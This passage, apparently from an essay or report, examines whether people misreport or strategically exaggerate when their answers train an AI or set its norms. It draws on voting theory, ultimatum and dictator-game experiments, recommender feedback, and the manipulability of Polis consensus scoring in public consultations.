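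Li's definition can't explain everything, since even a majority vote between two options fails his test, yet few people would be confused about how to vote. It fails because a supporter of A might vote for A and lose, or vote for B and see A win anyway. Indifference probably explains much of the misreporting under medians, since the people whose reports decided the outcome were more honest in both Cyprus and Karlsruhe. Explaining the rule more clearly might help people who are confused, but it would give indifferent people no new reason to be sincere, and might even teach them that their exact answer seldom matters.

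### From the laboratory to an AI consultation

These results suggest that if a developer averages answers on a scale, people who understand the rule and want to influence the result will exaggerate, because they can easily see which lie would help them. They are less likely to find a lie that involves giving money to a project they like less, or to risk one that could leave them with a worse option.

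But people may behave differently when the preferences are their own. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, invited 510 students to divide real donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a garden. Of these, 140 voted, in groups that each divided 100 euros by either the average or the median of their votes. Votes were no more extreme or spread out under the average than under the median. Only 5 of the 74 voters under the average said they had misreported, and 6 of the 66 under the median.

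Nobody could check those answers, and 140 votes are too few to rule out a modest difference. But if people had exaggerated as they did in the laboratory, the votes under the average should have been more extreme. Inexperience does not seem to fully explain this, because even in the first round in the Karlsruhe laboratory, only 21% of reports under the average were sincere. The donors had no payoff table and earned nothing from the result, so they may have seen the vote as a chance to express an opinion.

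A public consultation about an AI's conduct resembles the donation vote more than the laboratory experiments. People bring their own views, usually answer once, and may feel that lying about a moral question is wrong in a way that misreporting an assigned number is not. Paid raters are closer to the laboratory participants because they repeat similar tasks, but to learn in the same way, they would need to see how their answers affected the model.

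People in a real consultation might exaggerate more or less than the laboratory participants did. Students in Milan exaggerated for a few cents, and a committed campaigner has a far stronger motive. But the laboratory groups had between three and 21 members, and one person's lie moves an average much less in a consultation with a thousand participants. Many of the laboratory participants were also economics students, and 38% of those in the Milan averaging groups had studied game theory, so the general public might take longer to work out the best lie.

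AI advisers could remove that last obstacle. A computer can easily find the lie that nobody in Karlsruhe found, because there are only 5,151 ways to divide 100 units among three projects in whole numbers, and a short program can try them all. The adviser wouldn't need to know the other reports exactly, either. In the earlier budget example, the first voter's lie still works if any one of the other four puts everything on their favourite project. None of these experiments gave participants an AI adviser, so they don't show how many people would ask for advice or follow it.

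Advice would do less to encourage the risky lies that people avoided under the Borda count, unless the adviser could also predict how others would vote. Under the median, an honest adviser would tell people that no lie can help them, which could make strategyproof rules work better in practice than they did in these laboratory experiments. But rules that are safe only because the profitable lie is hard to find would no longer be safe.

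## Experiments in which people know they are training an AI

In most of the laboratory voting experiments, the researchers assigned each participant's preferences. Other researchers have let people act on their own values and told only a randomly chosen group of them that an AI would learn from their choices. A difference between the groups shows how knowing this affects what people choose.

### Refusing money to teach a bargaining AI

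The main experiments of this kind use the *ultimatum game*. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to refuse offers of less than about 30% of the total.

In the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people each accepted or refused 24 offers of a share of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. The researchers told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. In every round, a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded these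 players. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The players who were training the AI refused more of the unfair offers than the others did, but the groups did not differ on fair ones.

These players may have been investing in better offers for themselves, especially since they would keep three times as large a share of their winnings in the later session. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that added a group whose AI would face only other people. They plotted the acceptance rates and reported the differences as test statistics, which imply roughly the gaps below. A standard deviation here measures how much individuals within a group vary.

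| Group | Who would face the AI | People training it | People in the control group | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | The player | 110 | 103 | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Second experiment, for self | The player | 127 | 101 | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Second experiment, for others | Other participants | 107 | 101 | 0.7 standard deviations |

The last two groups did not differ significantly, so the prospect of a personal benefit seems to have had little effect. In the second experiment, the people training an AI also refused more offers of $4, which the researchers classed as fair. Some of them apparently wanted the AI to come closer to an even split.

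Players gave up very little money to teach the AI. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to teach fairness if more money were at stake. This limitation matters less for consultations about an AI's conduct, where answering usually costs participants nothing.

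### Habit, intuition and attention

The team's 2024 paper reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. People again changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers also checked whether people did this only because the webcam icon made them feel watched. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that people still gave up money when the icon was gone.

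The results were much the same in a version where nobody in the study would ever face the trained AI, according to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work. Players in that version could not have been trying to improve anyone's offers within the study, although some may have imagined that the AI would be used elsewhere. This is evidence against the possibility that people trained a fair AI for others because they expected others to do the same for them.

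Participants who had trained an AI in the first session kept up their new behaviour when they played again two or three days later, even though the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour had become a habit. But a session of about five minutes is short for forming a habit, and players may instead have decided in the first session which offers were acceptable and seen no reason to change their minds. Either way, someone who had refused money only to influence the AI should have gone back to accepting it.

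In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the team then tested whether people think through the consequences of what they teach. Participants trained an AI responder that would answer either their own proposals or other people's in a later session. This reverses the financial incentive. A player who accepts $2 gets that money now and also teaches the AI to accept $2, so the player can later propose to keep $8. Refusing gives up money in both sessions. Participants still refused unfair offers across three experiments, and the researchers concluded that participants were relying more on intuition than on deliberation.

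That conclusion holds only if deliberating means looking for the most profitable choice. A person who decided, after careful thought, that no AI should accept a bad deal would also have refused. The experiments are therefore good evidence against financial calculation, but we cannot tell from them whether people acted on reflex or conviction.

The most recent study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), suggests that the effect requires people to pay some attention to the training. Some participants could decide whether their choices would train an AI for future participants, and whether to read about how the training worked. Most agreed to the training without reading anything, and they played much like people who knew nothing about it. Those who read the information refused more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

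People chose whether to read, so the readers may already have differed from the others, perhaps by being more conscientious. But if the reading itself affected their answers, a single dataset could mix answers from people trying to teach the AI with answers from people just playing the game, and nothing would distinguish them. Volunteers in a public consultation are probably more like the readers, because the invitation tells them what their answers are for and most of them join for that reason.

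### Teaching or misreporting?

Suppose Ben would normally accept $2 rather than leave with nothing, but refuses it when he knows an AI is learning from him. Whether he has misreported depends on what the AI is supposed to learn.

If the developer wants the AI to learn the lowest offer people will accept, Ben is bluffing. An AI built to keep as much money as possible would offer him $2 if he behaved as usual. By refusing everything below $4, he gets it to offer $4. This is a strategic misreport, like Dina's when she wrote 10 instead of 6.

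If the developer wants the AI to learn how money should be split, the same refusal can be sincere. Ben may accept $2 in ordinary life because he could use the money, even though he thinks the offer is unfair. His usual behaviour would then teach the AI that such offers are fine, which he doesn't believe. In that case, the people who knew about the training gave better evidence of their values than the control group did.

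Treiman and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that they never told participants how the AI would use their choices, so participants had to guess. The AI could have learned to maximize its own earnings, to minimize the participant's or to make fair offers. The researchers expect people to refuse more offers if told that the AI is learning to maximize its own earnings. That would be a sensible response to a tough bargainer, but it would make the refusals a worse guide to what people consider fair.

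In the Government Technology article, Treiman gives the example of people who know they are training a self-driving car. They might drive with unusual care, and the car would learn to stop at yellow lights in a city where everyone else speeds through them. Their driving would mislead a developer who needs to predict what other drivers will do. It may still be an honest answer to how the car should drive, though these drivers may not have considered the danger of being the only car that stops.

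Developers who ask about an assistant's norms usually want to know how it should behave. Someone who lectures friends about their diets might still sincerely want an assistant that keeps quiet about diet. So a gap between what people do and what they teach an AI does not by itself show that they are misreporting.

Teaching becomes misreporting when someone gives an answer they think is wrong in order to correct for what the learner will do with it. Ben, for example, misreports if he considers $4 fair but refuses it because he expects the AI to settle slightly below whatever he accepts. A rater does the same by marking down a good critical reply to keep the assistant from moralising elsewhere.

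Sincere teaching is not always well meant. The 2023 paper mentions Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Any users who really wanted a bigoted chatbot would have been teaching it sincerely, unlike those who only wanted to embarrass Microsoft, but the company had good reason to reject what both groups taught.

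The evidence so far suggests that people weren't bluffing for personal gain. They refused unfair offers when only others would face the AI, when nobody in the study would face it, and when refusing cost them money in both sessions. But the evidence doesn't show that the refusals expressed a considered view. Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that players may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair.

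Researchers could separate these explanations by asking players privately, with no effect on any AI, for the lowest offer they consider fair. Players who refuse only offers below that level are acting on their stated view, while those who also refuse offers they called fair are exaggerating. Researchers could also get an honest benchmark by letting each player set the AI's offer directly and then using one player's setting, chosen at random.

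Researchers could also vary what players believe about the other people training the AI. Players who are simply expressing a standard should refuse the same offers whether the others are strict or lenient, while players trying to move an average should refuse more when the others are lenient. Researchers could test whether the effect is a reflex by asking people to explain each choice before making it, which should shrink the effect if it depends on not thinking.

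### Listeners who train a music player

People who use recommender systems train an AI every day. In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. Just before the second session, some heard that the algorithm would now focus more on "likes" and "dislikes", some heard that it would focus more on listening time, and the rest heard nothing about it. The player chose every song at random, so the recommendations could not have caused any differences in behaviour. The final analysis covered 657 of the 750 participants.

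People who heard about the buttons rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 among those who heard about listening time. The group without information fell in between. Expecting personal recommendations at the end also made a difference:

| Behaviour in the second session | Increase among people who expected recommendations |
|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | 3.6 |
| Songs skipped within five seconds | 3.0 |
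| Other clicks on the player's controls | 6.9 |

They also spent less time on each song, apparently giving up some enjoyment to tell the algorithm more. Expecting recommendations led people who used music recommendation services more than once a week to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users.

Participants may have been doing only what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people used the other controls more even though no instructions mentioned them. Participants who were told about listening time also rated fewer songs than the group without information, though their instructions did not mention ratings. But if people were adapting purely to get better recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have had a larger effect on those who expected to receive recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign that it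 did. Many participants may have been helping the system learn, in whatever way it seemed to work, out of habit or courtesy.

Much of this behaviour is communication, not misreporting. A listener who presses "like" on a song they enjoy because they know the algorithm counts likes is accurately reporting their taste in a form the algorithm can use. Some people told the researchers that they keep separate accounts for different moods or browse in a private window, which withholds information without falsifying it. A listener who ignores a song they enjoy to avoid getting too many similar ones comes closer to misreporting, because this gives a false impression of their opinion of the song.

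### Several people training one model

An AI's norms usually come from many people, which could weaken the motive to teach it. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* using the *dictator game*, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. Each dictator chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points worth real money. A machine-learning algorithm then used such choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st round. The prediction determined the payments for that round, which made up half of the total.

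| Whose choices trained the algorithm | Whose payments it decided | Dictators' choices |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | The dictator's own pair | Less selfish |
| The dictator's alone | A different pair | About the same as above |
| The dictator's and one other's | Both dictators' pairs | More selfish |
| The dictator's and 99 others' | The dictator's own pair | More selfish |

Sharing the training with 99 others made people more selfish, and money alone does not seem to explain this. A dictator who shares the training hardly affects their own later payment, so the immediate payment matters more. But dictators who trained the algorithm for a different pair had no later payment at stake either, and they were no more selfish than those who trained it for themselves. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing the training gave people an excuse, because they felt less responsible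 for what the algorithm would do. The journal version (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025) adds that the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions.

When two dictators trained the same algorithm, those who expected others to be selfish were more selfish themselves. If they had been competing over the algorithm, a fair-minded dictator who expected a selfish partner should have chosen more generously to offset the partner's influence. The result is only weak evidence against competition, because selfish people may be more likely to assume that others are selfish too.

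A companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), seems at first to contradict the ultimatum experiments. Dictators did not change their behaviour when told that their choices would also train an algorithm for a future pair of strangers, or when they were given a payment that depended on that pair's earnings. They chose more equal divisions only when there was also an even chance that their later payment would be swapped with the receiver's, so that an algorithm trained on selfish choices could reduce their own earnings.

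However, the comparison groups in the two sets of studies differ. Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who were not. In the dictator experiments, everyone was training one, and the researchers varied only whom it would affect. People may behave better once they know that a machine is learning from them, but not improve further when told that it will affect more people. The games also differ, since a responder who refuses an unfair offer punishes someone stingy, while a generous dictator has to give money away.

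None of these experiments set people with opposing aims against one another. All the responders stood to gain from a proposer that made higher offers, and listeners were tuning their own recommendations. Even the two dictators who shared an algorithm earned more if it favoured dictators. The results show that people shape training data when they know they are training an AI, but not that they exaggerate to outweigh others who want the opposite.

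No published experiment appears to have told people with opposing moral or political views that their answers would train one shared model, and compared them with similar people who believed their answers would train nothing. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI knew they were helping to choose a chatbot's rules, but the project had no such comparison group. A direct test could ask people how readily an assistant should offer moral criticism and show them how others had answered. It could tell some that the developer would use the average answer, others that it would use the median, and a control group that their answers would train nothing. If people like Dina wrote 10 more often when they expected the average than when they expected the median, they would be exaggerating against one another. If their answers differed from the control group's by the same amount under both rules,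 they would more likely be teaching.

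## Coordinated blocs and the record of Polis

Most of the experiments so far tested people who acted alone, but in a public consultation a campaign can tell its supporters what to answer or recruit people who would not otherwise have taken part. A rule that stops one of these tactics may not stop the other.

### Exaggerating and recruiting

Suppose 101 people hold views on how much moral criticism an assistant should offer, with one person at each whole number from 0 to 100. The mean and median are both 50. A campaign that wants more criticism could persuade the 25 people with views from 60 to 84 to report 100, or it could recruit ten newcomers instead.

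| | Mean | Median | Median with evenly spaced fixed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 people exaggerate | 56.9 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten newcomers report 100 | 54.5 | 55 | 52.3 |
| Ten newcomers report 60 | 50.9 | 55 | 52.3 |
| 25 exaggerate and ten newcomers report 100 | 60.8 | 55 | 52.3 |

The exaggeration raises the mean by 6.9 points, which brings the result closer to what all 25 people want. It doesn't move the median, which is group-strategyproof on a single scale. But ten newcomers who answer 100 raise the mean by 4.5 points and the median by 5, and the median would also rise by 5 if they honestly reported 60. These effects are the same if the newcomers are one person with ten accounts.

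Strategyproofness takes the list of participants as given. It removes the reason to lie about a view, but not the reason to bring friends.

In a divided group, newcomers can affect the median far more than the mean. If 51 people want 20 and 50 want 80, the median is 20. Adding two newcomers who want 80 moves the median to 80 but raises the mean by only 0.6. A developer can limit this effect by taking the median after adding evenly spaced fixed votes. In this example the result then moves by one point, and still nobody has a reason to exaggerate. Random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides, also limits what recruiting can achieve, since ten newcomers in a group of 111 have only a 9% chance that one of them is chosen.

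### How large a bloc has to be

When people vote for one of several options, a bloc can change the result only if the contest is close. Imagine 10,000 people choosing among three draft rules, where the draft with the most votes wins. Each person independently has a 45% chance of favouring A, a 45% chance of favouring B and a 10% chance of favouring C. The gap between A and B will be less than about 95 votes roughly two-thirds of the time. If 95 supporters of C prefer B to A and agree to vote for B, they raise B's chance of winning from about 50% to 84%.

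The typical gap grows with the square root of the number of voters, n, so a bloc needs to be only ten times as large when there are a hundred times as many voters. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that under almost all common voting rules, a bloc much smaller than √n can hardly ever change the result, while one much larger than √n can nearly always make any option win. Between these sizes, the bloc's power grows smoothly. Walsh's simulations of the single transferable vote, in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), fit this pattern, with a bloc of about √n people able to make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time.

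Xia (2022) found in *The Impact of a Coalition* that, for many common voting rules, the chance that some bloc of up to B people among n voters could gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to B/√n until it levels off. If somebody can also alter a fixed share of the ballots, however small, the chance no longer shrinks as the electorate grows.

For a consultation with 1,002 participants, √n is about 32, or 3% of them. For one with 33,547, it is 183, or 0.5%. A larger crowd makes a lone liar less important, but it also lowers the share of participants that a bloc needs.

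These results depend heavily on contests being close, so the square root is best read as a warning about evenly balanced questions. Mossel and colleagues assume that people vote independently and that every option keeps a real chance of winning however many people vote. If A had 50% support in the example and B 40%, A would lead by about 1,000 votes, and the bloc of 95 could not change the outcome. Xia's general theorem also covers cases in which a bloc has almost no chance until it makes up a fixed share of the electorate.

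A small bloc also needs to know something about everyone else's votes. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) asked when a group can see that a lie might benefit it just by comparing the outcomes possible after an honest report with those possible after the lie. Under any rule that always elects an option ranked first by more than half the voters, a group with less than half the votes can never see this, because the outsiders could still bring about any outcome. With at least three voters and three options, some bare majority can, except when there are exactly four voters and three options. So the 95 supporters of C need a poll or some other sign that C has no real chance of winning. Some consultations provide one by displaying results while voting is still open.

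### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, the website that Anthropic used for Collective Constitutional AI, does not elect a winner or take an average. Organisers use it to find statements that people with different outlooks accept. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works:

1. *Statements.* The organisers write a prompt and some opening statements, and participants add their own. Under strict moderation, a new statement stays hidden until a moderator accepts it. Otherwise it can appear at once, and a moderator may remove it later. Polis counts authors as agreeing with their own statements, although some seem not to.
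2. *Votes.* Participants see one statement at a time. Polis keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and records "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. It fills the gaps in a column with the average of the votes in it. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
3. *Routing.* A weighted lottery decides which statement each person sees next.
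4. *Projection.* A standard technique, principal components analysis, finds the two directions along which participants differ most and places everyone on a flat map. People who vote alike end up close together. Because people with few votes would otherwise bunch up in the middle, Polis moves them outwards.
5. *Opinion groups.* A clustering algorithm divides the map into two, three, four or five groups, and Polis picks the number that separates people most cleanly. To stop the display from flickering, a new number has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it.
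6. *Consensus.* For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement as (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted). It multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's consensus score.

Because the score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, a statement needs support in every group to score well. If 90% of one group and 10% of another agree, the score is about 0.09. If half of each group agree, it is 0.25. Small and colleagues intend the score to protect minorities from the majority, and it gives a group of 100 the same weight as a group of 500.

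### A veto for any group

The same protection can let a bloc block a statement that most other participants accept. Suppose 1,000 participants form two groups of 500, and 80% of each group agree that the assistant should keep its moral views to itself unless someone asks. A campaign then brings in 100 supporters, who all disagree.

| | Agreement among all participants | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
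| Before the campaign | 80% | 0.64 |
| The 100 join one of the two groups | 73% | 0.53 |
| The 100 form a third group | 73% | 0.006 |

If the newcomers form a separate group, the statement's score falls by 99%, even though nearly three-quarters of all participants still agree with it. A bland statement with 55% support in each of the three groups would score 0.17 and rank far higher.

The campaign cannot promote its own statements this way. If all 100 newcomers and 20% of each of the other groups support a statement, it scores 0.04. Doubling the size of the campaign would barely change that score.

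Audrey Tang, a programmer who worked on the Taiwanese consultations described below and later became the country's digital minister, has often made this second point. According to Tang, mobilising 2,000 people to vote in exactly the same way does not enlarge their group on the map, and they still have to convince the significant minorities. The page for the consultation on Uber, *UberX 自用車載客*, similarly told participants that the system was not a head count and that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point.

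That is a fair description of the map, but the number of people on each side still affects the calculation behind it. Each participant has a row in the table, so a large bloc influences which disagreements become the map's two directions. It can also change what an existing group appears to think. Suppose 480 of the 600 people in one group support compulsory insurance for drivers, and 600 newcomers who oppose it land in the same group. Support there falls from 80% to 40%, which halves the statement's score. Tang also says that each statement needs the approval of all the different groups. That requirement gives every group a veto.

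A campaign can achieve all it wants with a veto. If a developer writes rules only where the groups agree, the assistant gets no rule about moral criticism when the statement fails, which may satisfy people who want it to moralise freely. But the votes look the same if the 100 are a religious minority with a sincere objection, and the score is meant to make sure that such a minority counts. Polis cannot take the veto away from an organised campaign without also taking it away from the minority.

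### How the software and its organisers affect a bloc's influence

Whether 100 people get their own group depends partly on how the software counts groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations from a collection of 271. Of the 114 with a reported number of groups, 85 had two, 20 had three, 6 had four and 3 had five. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the number of groups. When Gelauff recalculated that number from the final votes alone, it matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. It was higher in 33 and lower in 9.

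With the same votes from the same 100 people, a statement can score 0.53 under one calculation and 0.006 under the other, and Gelauff points out that neither number is more correct. Developers who use Polis to write rules could check which statements still score well under several different groupings.

Routing affects how many people get to judge a statement. From the source code, Gelauff reconstructed the weight that a statement receives in the lottery, and it agrees with the formula that Small and colleagues published:

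priority = (a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5)))²

Here S is the number of votes so far, a and p are the estimated shares of voters who agree and pass, and E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor helps new statements get their first votes. The formula favours agreement. When two statements have the same E, one that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of one that everyone opposed after ten votes each, and 961 times after 30. In a less extreme case, a statement with seven votes for and three against has four times the weight of one with three for and seven against.

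Early voters can therefore influence how often later participants see a statement. Until January 2018, however, every statement had an equal chance of appearing, and a fault in the code made the chances equal again from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from the later period with others to find out how much early voters' influence matters.

People who vote on more statements also have more influence on the results. In Gelauff's collection, the median conversation had 332 participants, but the median number of votes per statement was about 79 because most people see only some of the statements. If 20 more people joined a conversation of that size and voted on everything, they would make up 6% of the participants but cast a fifth of the votes on each statement. This can happen without anyone lying, because in an open consultation the people who care most stay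 longer.

Polis usually recognises a participant by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. It may count people more than once if they delete their cookies or do not store them, and it cannot always distinguish these accidental duplicates from deliberate ones. Organisers can ask people to log in, but that discourages some from taking part.

Polis moderators can keep a campaign's statements from reaching a vote. In the conversations where new statements kept appearing, they rejected 45% of participants' submissions. Because moderators can reject repeated points, they limit one tactic that worked in the simulations by Syed and colleagues, where coalitions crowded out other people's reasons by repeating their own. But a biased moderator could do more damage than most blocs. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on benevolent moderators. They hope to let participants share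 the work, but warn that some might use moderation powers to silence others.

### When turning up in numbers is fair

The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, says in *Gaming Polis* that there are several ways to game the system, but that many are trivial to detect in the data and most organisations need not worry. It gives no examples, because details would help attackers, so outsiders cannot check how much manipulation the Project would catch. It offers large organisations help against networks of automated accounts and targeted attacks.

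The organisation also insists that extremism is not gaming, and that a large turnout from one camp is extremely valuable. Organisers may know less about that camp than they think, and its members may never have had a chance to respond to others' opinions.

A Danish consultation about the future of the school system shows what can go wrong when organisers play down a bloc. In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng retell the account of the researchers who helped run it. Unionised teachers "bombed" the municipality's Facebook page with messages that questioned the authority of the whole process. The researchers had asked participants to label their posts with hashtags, and they mapped which hashtags appeared together. The teachers mostly ignored the labelling, so their protest appeared on the map as one small topic among many, surrounded by requests for better local services, although the teachers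 were one of the most important groups involved.

The teachers were organised and, as far as anyone can tell, sincere, so by the definitions used here they formed a bloc but did not misreport. The Computational Democracy Project is right that organisers should want to hear from such people. Whether to count them in proportion to their turnout depends on what the organisers later claim. A bloc's high turnout does not make a report of what participants think inaccurate, but it can distort a report of what the public wants from its AI.

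### Three consultations

Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, part of a programme called vTaiwan, gave both sides a good reason to organise. According to *vTaiwan*, an account written in 2016, the government had promised to act on points of consensus or explain why it could not. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers through their own networks and used Facebook advertisements to reach a more varied public. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants and 47,539 votes. Small and colleagues excluded participants who cast fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238.

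Moats and Tseng followed the conversation day by day. The algorithm divided participants into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Those two came to look like a camp for Uber and a camp against it. Eleven of the statements they list from the second day arrived within 49 minutes. Nearly all eleven attacked Uber or blamed the government for failing to control it, and three made almost the same argument at length.

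An organised group, one angry author or a message that had just reached a lot of taxi drivers could have produced that burst. Moats and Tseng treat the complaints about the government as a line of argument rather than a campaign. The moderator deleted four of the eleven, possibly because they were too long. A shorter statement, which the moderator probably wrote to replace them, called on the government to suspend Uber and added that citizens need not give their opinions on the matter. It drew more "disagree" votes than any other statement in the consultation, so the burst, if anyone organised it, did not win over the other side.

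Uber knew how to mobilise its customers. During a dispute with the mayor of New York that same summer, it used its app to direct them to a petition and offered free rides to a rally, according to UCLA Newsroom. The mayor and the city council received 17,000 emails. A tenth of that number of people would have doubled the size of the Taiwanese consultation. This proves only that Uber had the means to mobilise customers, not that it did so in Taiwan.

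The 2016 account mentions that a group of volunteers from g0v, the community of programmers who built vTaiwan, joined most of the polls to evaluate the system. They had no evident plan to tilt the results, but they understood the software far better than a taxi driver using it for the first time.

The largest conversation in Gelauff's study came from Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement that asked its early supporters in 2018 what it should stand for. It drew 33,547 participants and more than two million votes, or about 60 each. More than a quarter of the responses came in the first 24 hours. Such a rush is normal when a movement launches, though it might look like an attack in a consultation that had been running quietly for weeks. A faction that wanted to steer the programme could therefore have hidden in it easily. The consultation was also designed for a single political camp, so its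 results could not be used to judge the views of Germans in general.

Collective Constitutional AI used an invited sample, so no large group of outsiders could turn up and vote. Participants cast about 38 votes each, or about 139 for each statement that passed moderation. Moderators rejected roughly three-quarters of the submissions, which gave them more influence over the final constitution than any participant had. Because a statement needed support from both opinion groups, either group could in effect block a rule.

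### Reading a record with no reported attacks

No published account appears to document an organised bloc in any of these three consultations. This is some evidence that crude attacks are rare, because Polis data are often public and a few hundred accounts with identical votes would be easy to notice.

Failing to find blocs is weaker evidence against careful blocs than against careless ones. If an investigator checked 119 conversations with a test that catches one bloc in ten and found none, up to a quarter of the conversations could still contain a bloc, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a test that caught every bloc, the limit would be 2.5%. Gelauff, who was studying how design choices affect results rather than looking for blocs, excluded two of the 271 conversations because of concerns about the integrity of their votes. Those concerns don't necessarily mean that anyone attacked,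 since duplicate or test votes can also look suspicious.

The available data also lack much of what an investigator would need. They include votes and the times they were cast, but not a full history of moderation or of the statements each person saw. A campaign that reaches its supporters by private message leaves no direct trace in the votes.

Campaigns may also have had little reason to try to influence past Polis conversations. Half of those in Gelauff's study had 332 participants or fewer, and many concerned local or national questions. Campaigns would have more to gain from influencing the rules of an assistant that very many people use. The Uber consultation is the most useful precedent, because its participants knew that the result could change the law, but it is a single case from 2015, before Polis used weighted routing.

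### Choosing the participants

Organisers can pick the participants themselves instead of letting anyone join. Suppose 1% of adults support a campaign. A random sample of 1,002 adults would contain about ten supporters, and hardly ever more than 20. In an open consultation of the same size, the campaign could send hundreds.

Several later exercises recruited their participants by sampling. Tang describes a Taiwanese exercise with a stratified sample of 447 people, chosen to match the population on characteristics such as age and region. Tang adds that Engaged California, a state programme, did the same. The Napolitan Institute, an American pollster, used its own polling methods to reach more than 2,400 people, on average about five from each congressional district. None of these organisers was an AI developer. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, a bloc would also have had to get its changes past the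 company's internal review.

Sampling does not keep a campaign out completely, because people can decline an invitation. If the campaign's supporters are 1% of those invited but ten times as likely as everyone else to accept, they will make up about 9% of the participants. That is about 92 people out of 1,002, nearly as many as the 100 who defeated a statement in the earlier example. Matching the sample by age and region would not correct this if the supporters come from every age group and region. Organisers can reduce the problem by sending an invitation that does not reveal the subject, and by paying everyone the same fee so that less committed people accept too. Anthropic's invitation stated its purpose openly, which was more honest but more likely to attract people with strong views on chatbots.

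## Telling a strategic answer from a sincere, careless or unstable one

Choosing participants by lot keeps most campaigners out of a consultation, but the developer still has to interpret the participants' answers. Suppose the developer averages the answers to the question about moral criticism. Jonas wants 10 and writes 10. Karin wants 7, but she expects the average to be about 5, so she also writes 10 to raise it.

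Adding participants doesn't help distinguish sincere answers from strategic ones. If 20% of a group want 10, 10% want 7 and everyone is honest, the group submits 20% tens and 10% sevens. A group in which 10% want 10 and 20% want 7 submits the same percentages if half of those who want 7 write 10. This is true whether the groups have a hundred members or a million. To tell them apart, the developer needs other evidence that differs between people who want 10 and people who exaggerate.

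### What could separate them

One option is to ask again under random dictatorship, the lottery that adopts one participant's number. Karin would then get 10 if the developer drew her, so she has a reason to write 7. The table shows what four people who all wrote 10 the first time might do next:

| Person | Asked again under the average | Asked under the lottery | Choosing between sample replies |
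|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 10 | 10 | 10 | Picks the most critical |
| Wants 7 and exaggerates | 10 | 7 | Picks the most critical, if careful |
| Clicks without reading | Any number, or 10 again | Any number, or 10 again | No pattern, or always the same button |
| Wavers between 7 and 10 | 7 to 10 | 7 to 10 | Varies |

Only the lottery can distinguish a careful exaggerator from someone who sincerely means 10, but a person whose opinion wavers might also write 7 under the lottery. The developer therefore needs a comparison group that answers twice under the averaging rule. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people who first wrote 10 give a lower number under the lottery, and 15 out of 100 in the comparison group give a lower number the second time. About 25 of every 100 tens are then due to the averaging rule, but the developer can't tell which of the 40 people exaggerated. The test also fails if Karin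 repeats her 10 under the lottery to avoid looking inconsistent.

The developer could instead compare what people say with what they choose when the choice affects them. If Karin asks for 10 for everybody but sets her own assistant to 7, she may be exaggerating, or she may sincerely believe that other people need more moral advice than she does. A gap between the two answers doesn't prove a lie, just as it didn't in the experiments where people refused money to teach an AI fairness.

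Asking related questions can expose a careless exaggerator, who writes 10 but then prefers the sample reply written to match a 7, but it doesn't expose someone who answers every question as a person who wants 10 would.

Timing and similarity are better evidence of coordination than of insincerity. Hundreds of accounts that give the same answers within an hour probably belong to a campaign, but its supporters may mean what they say. Slow answers are ambiguous too. In Polis conversations, Gelauff found that people took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed, and they were slower to disagree in 153 of 155 conversations. A developer who treated hesitation as a sign of lying would suspect people more often when they voted against the majority.

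### How often honest people change their minds

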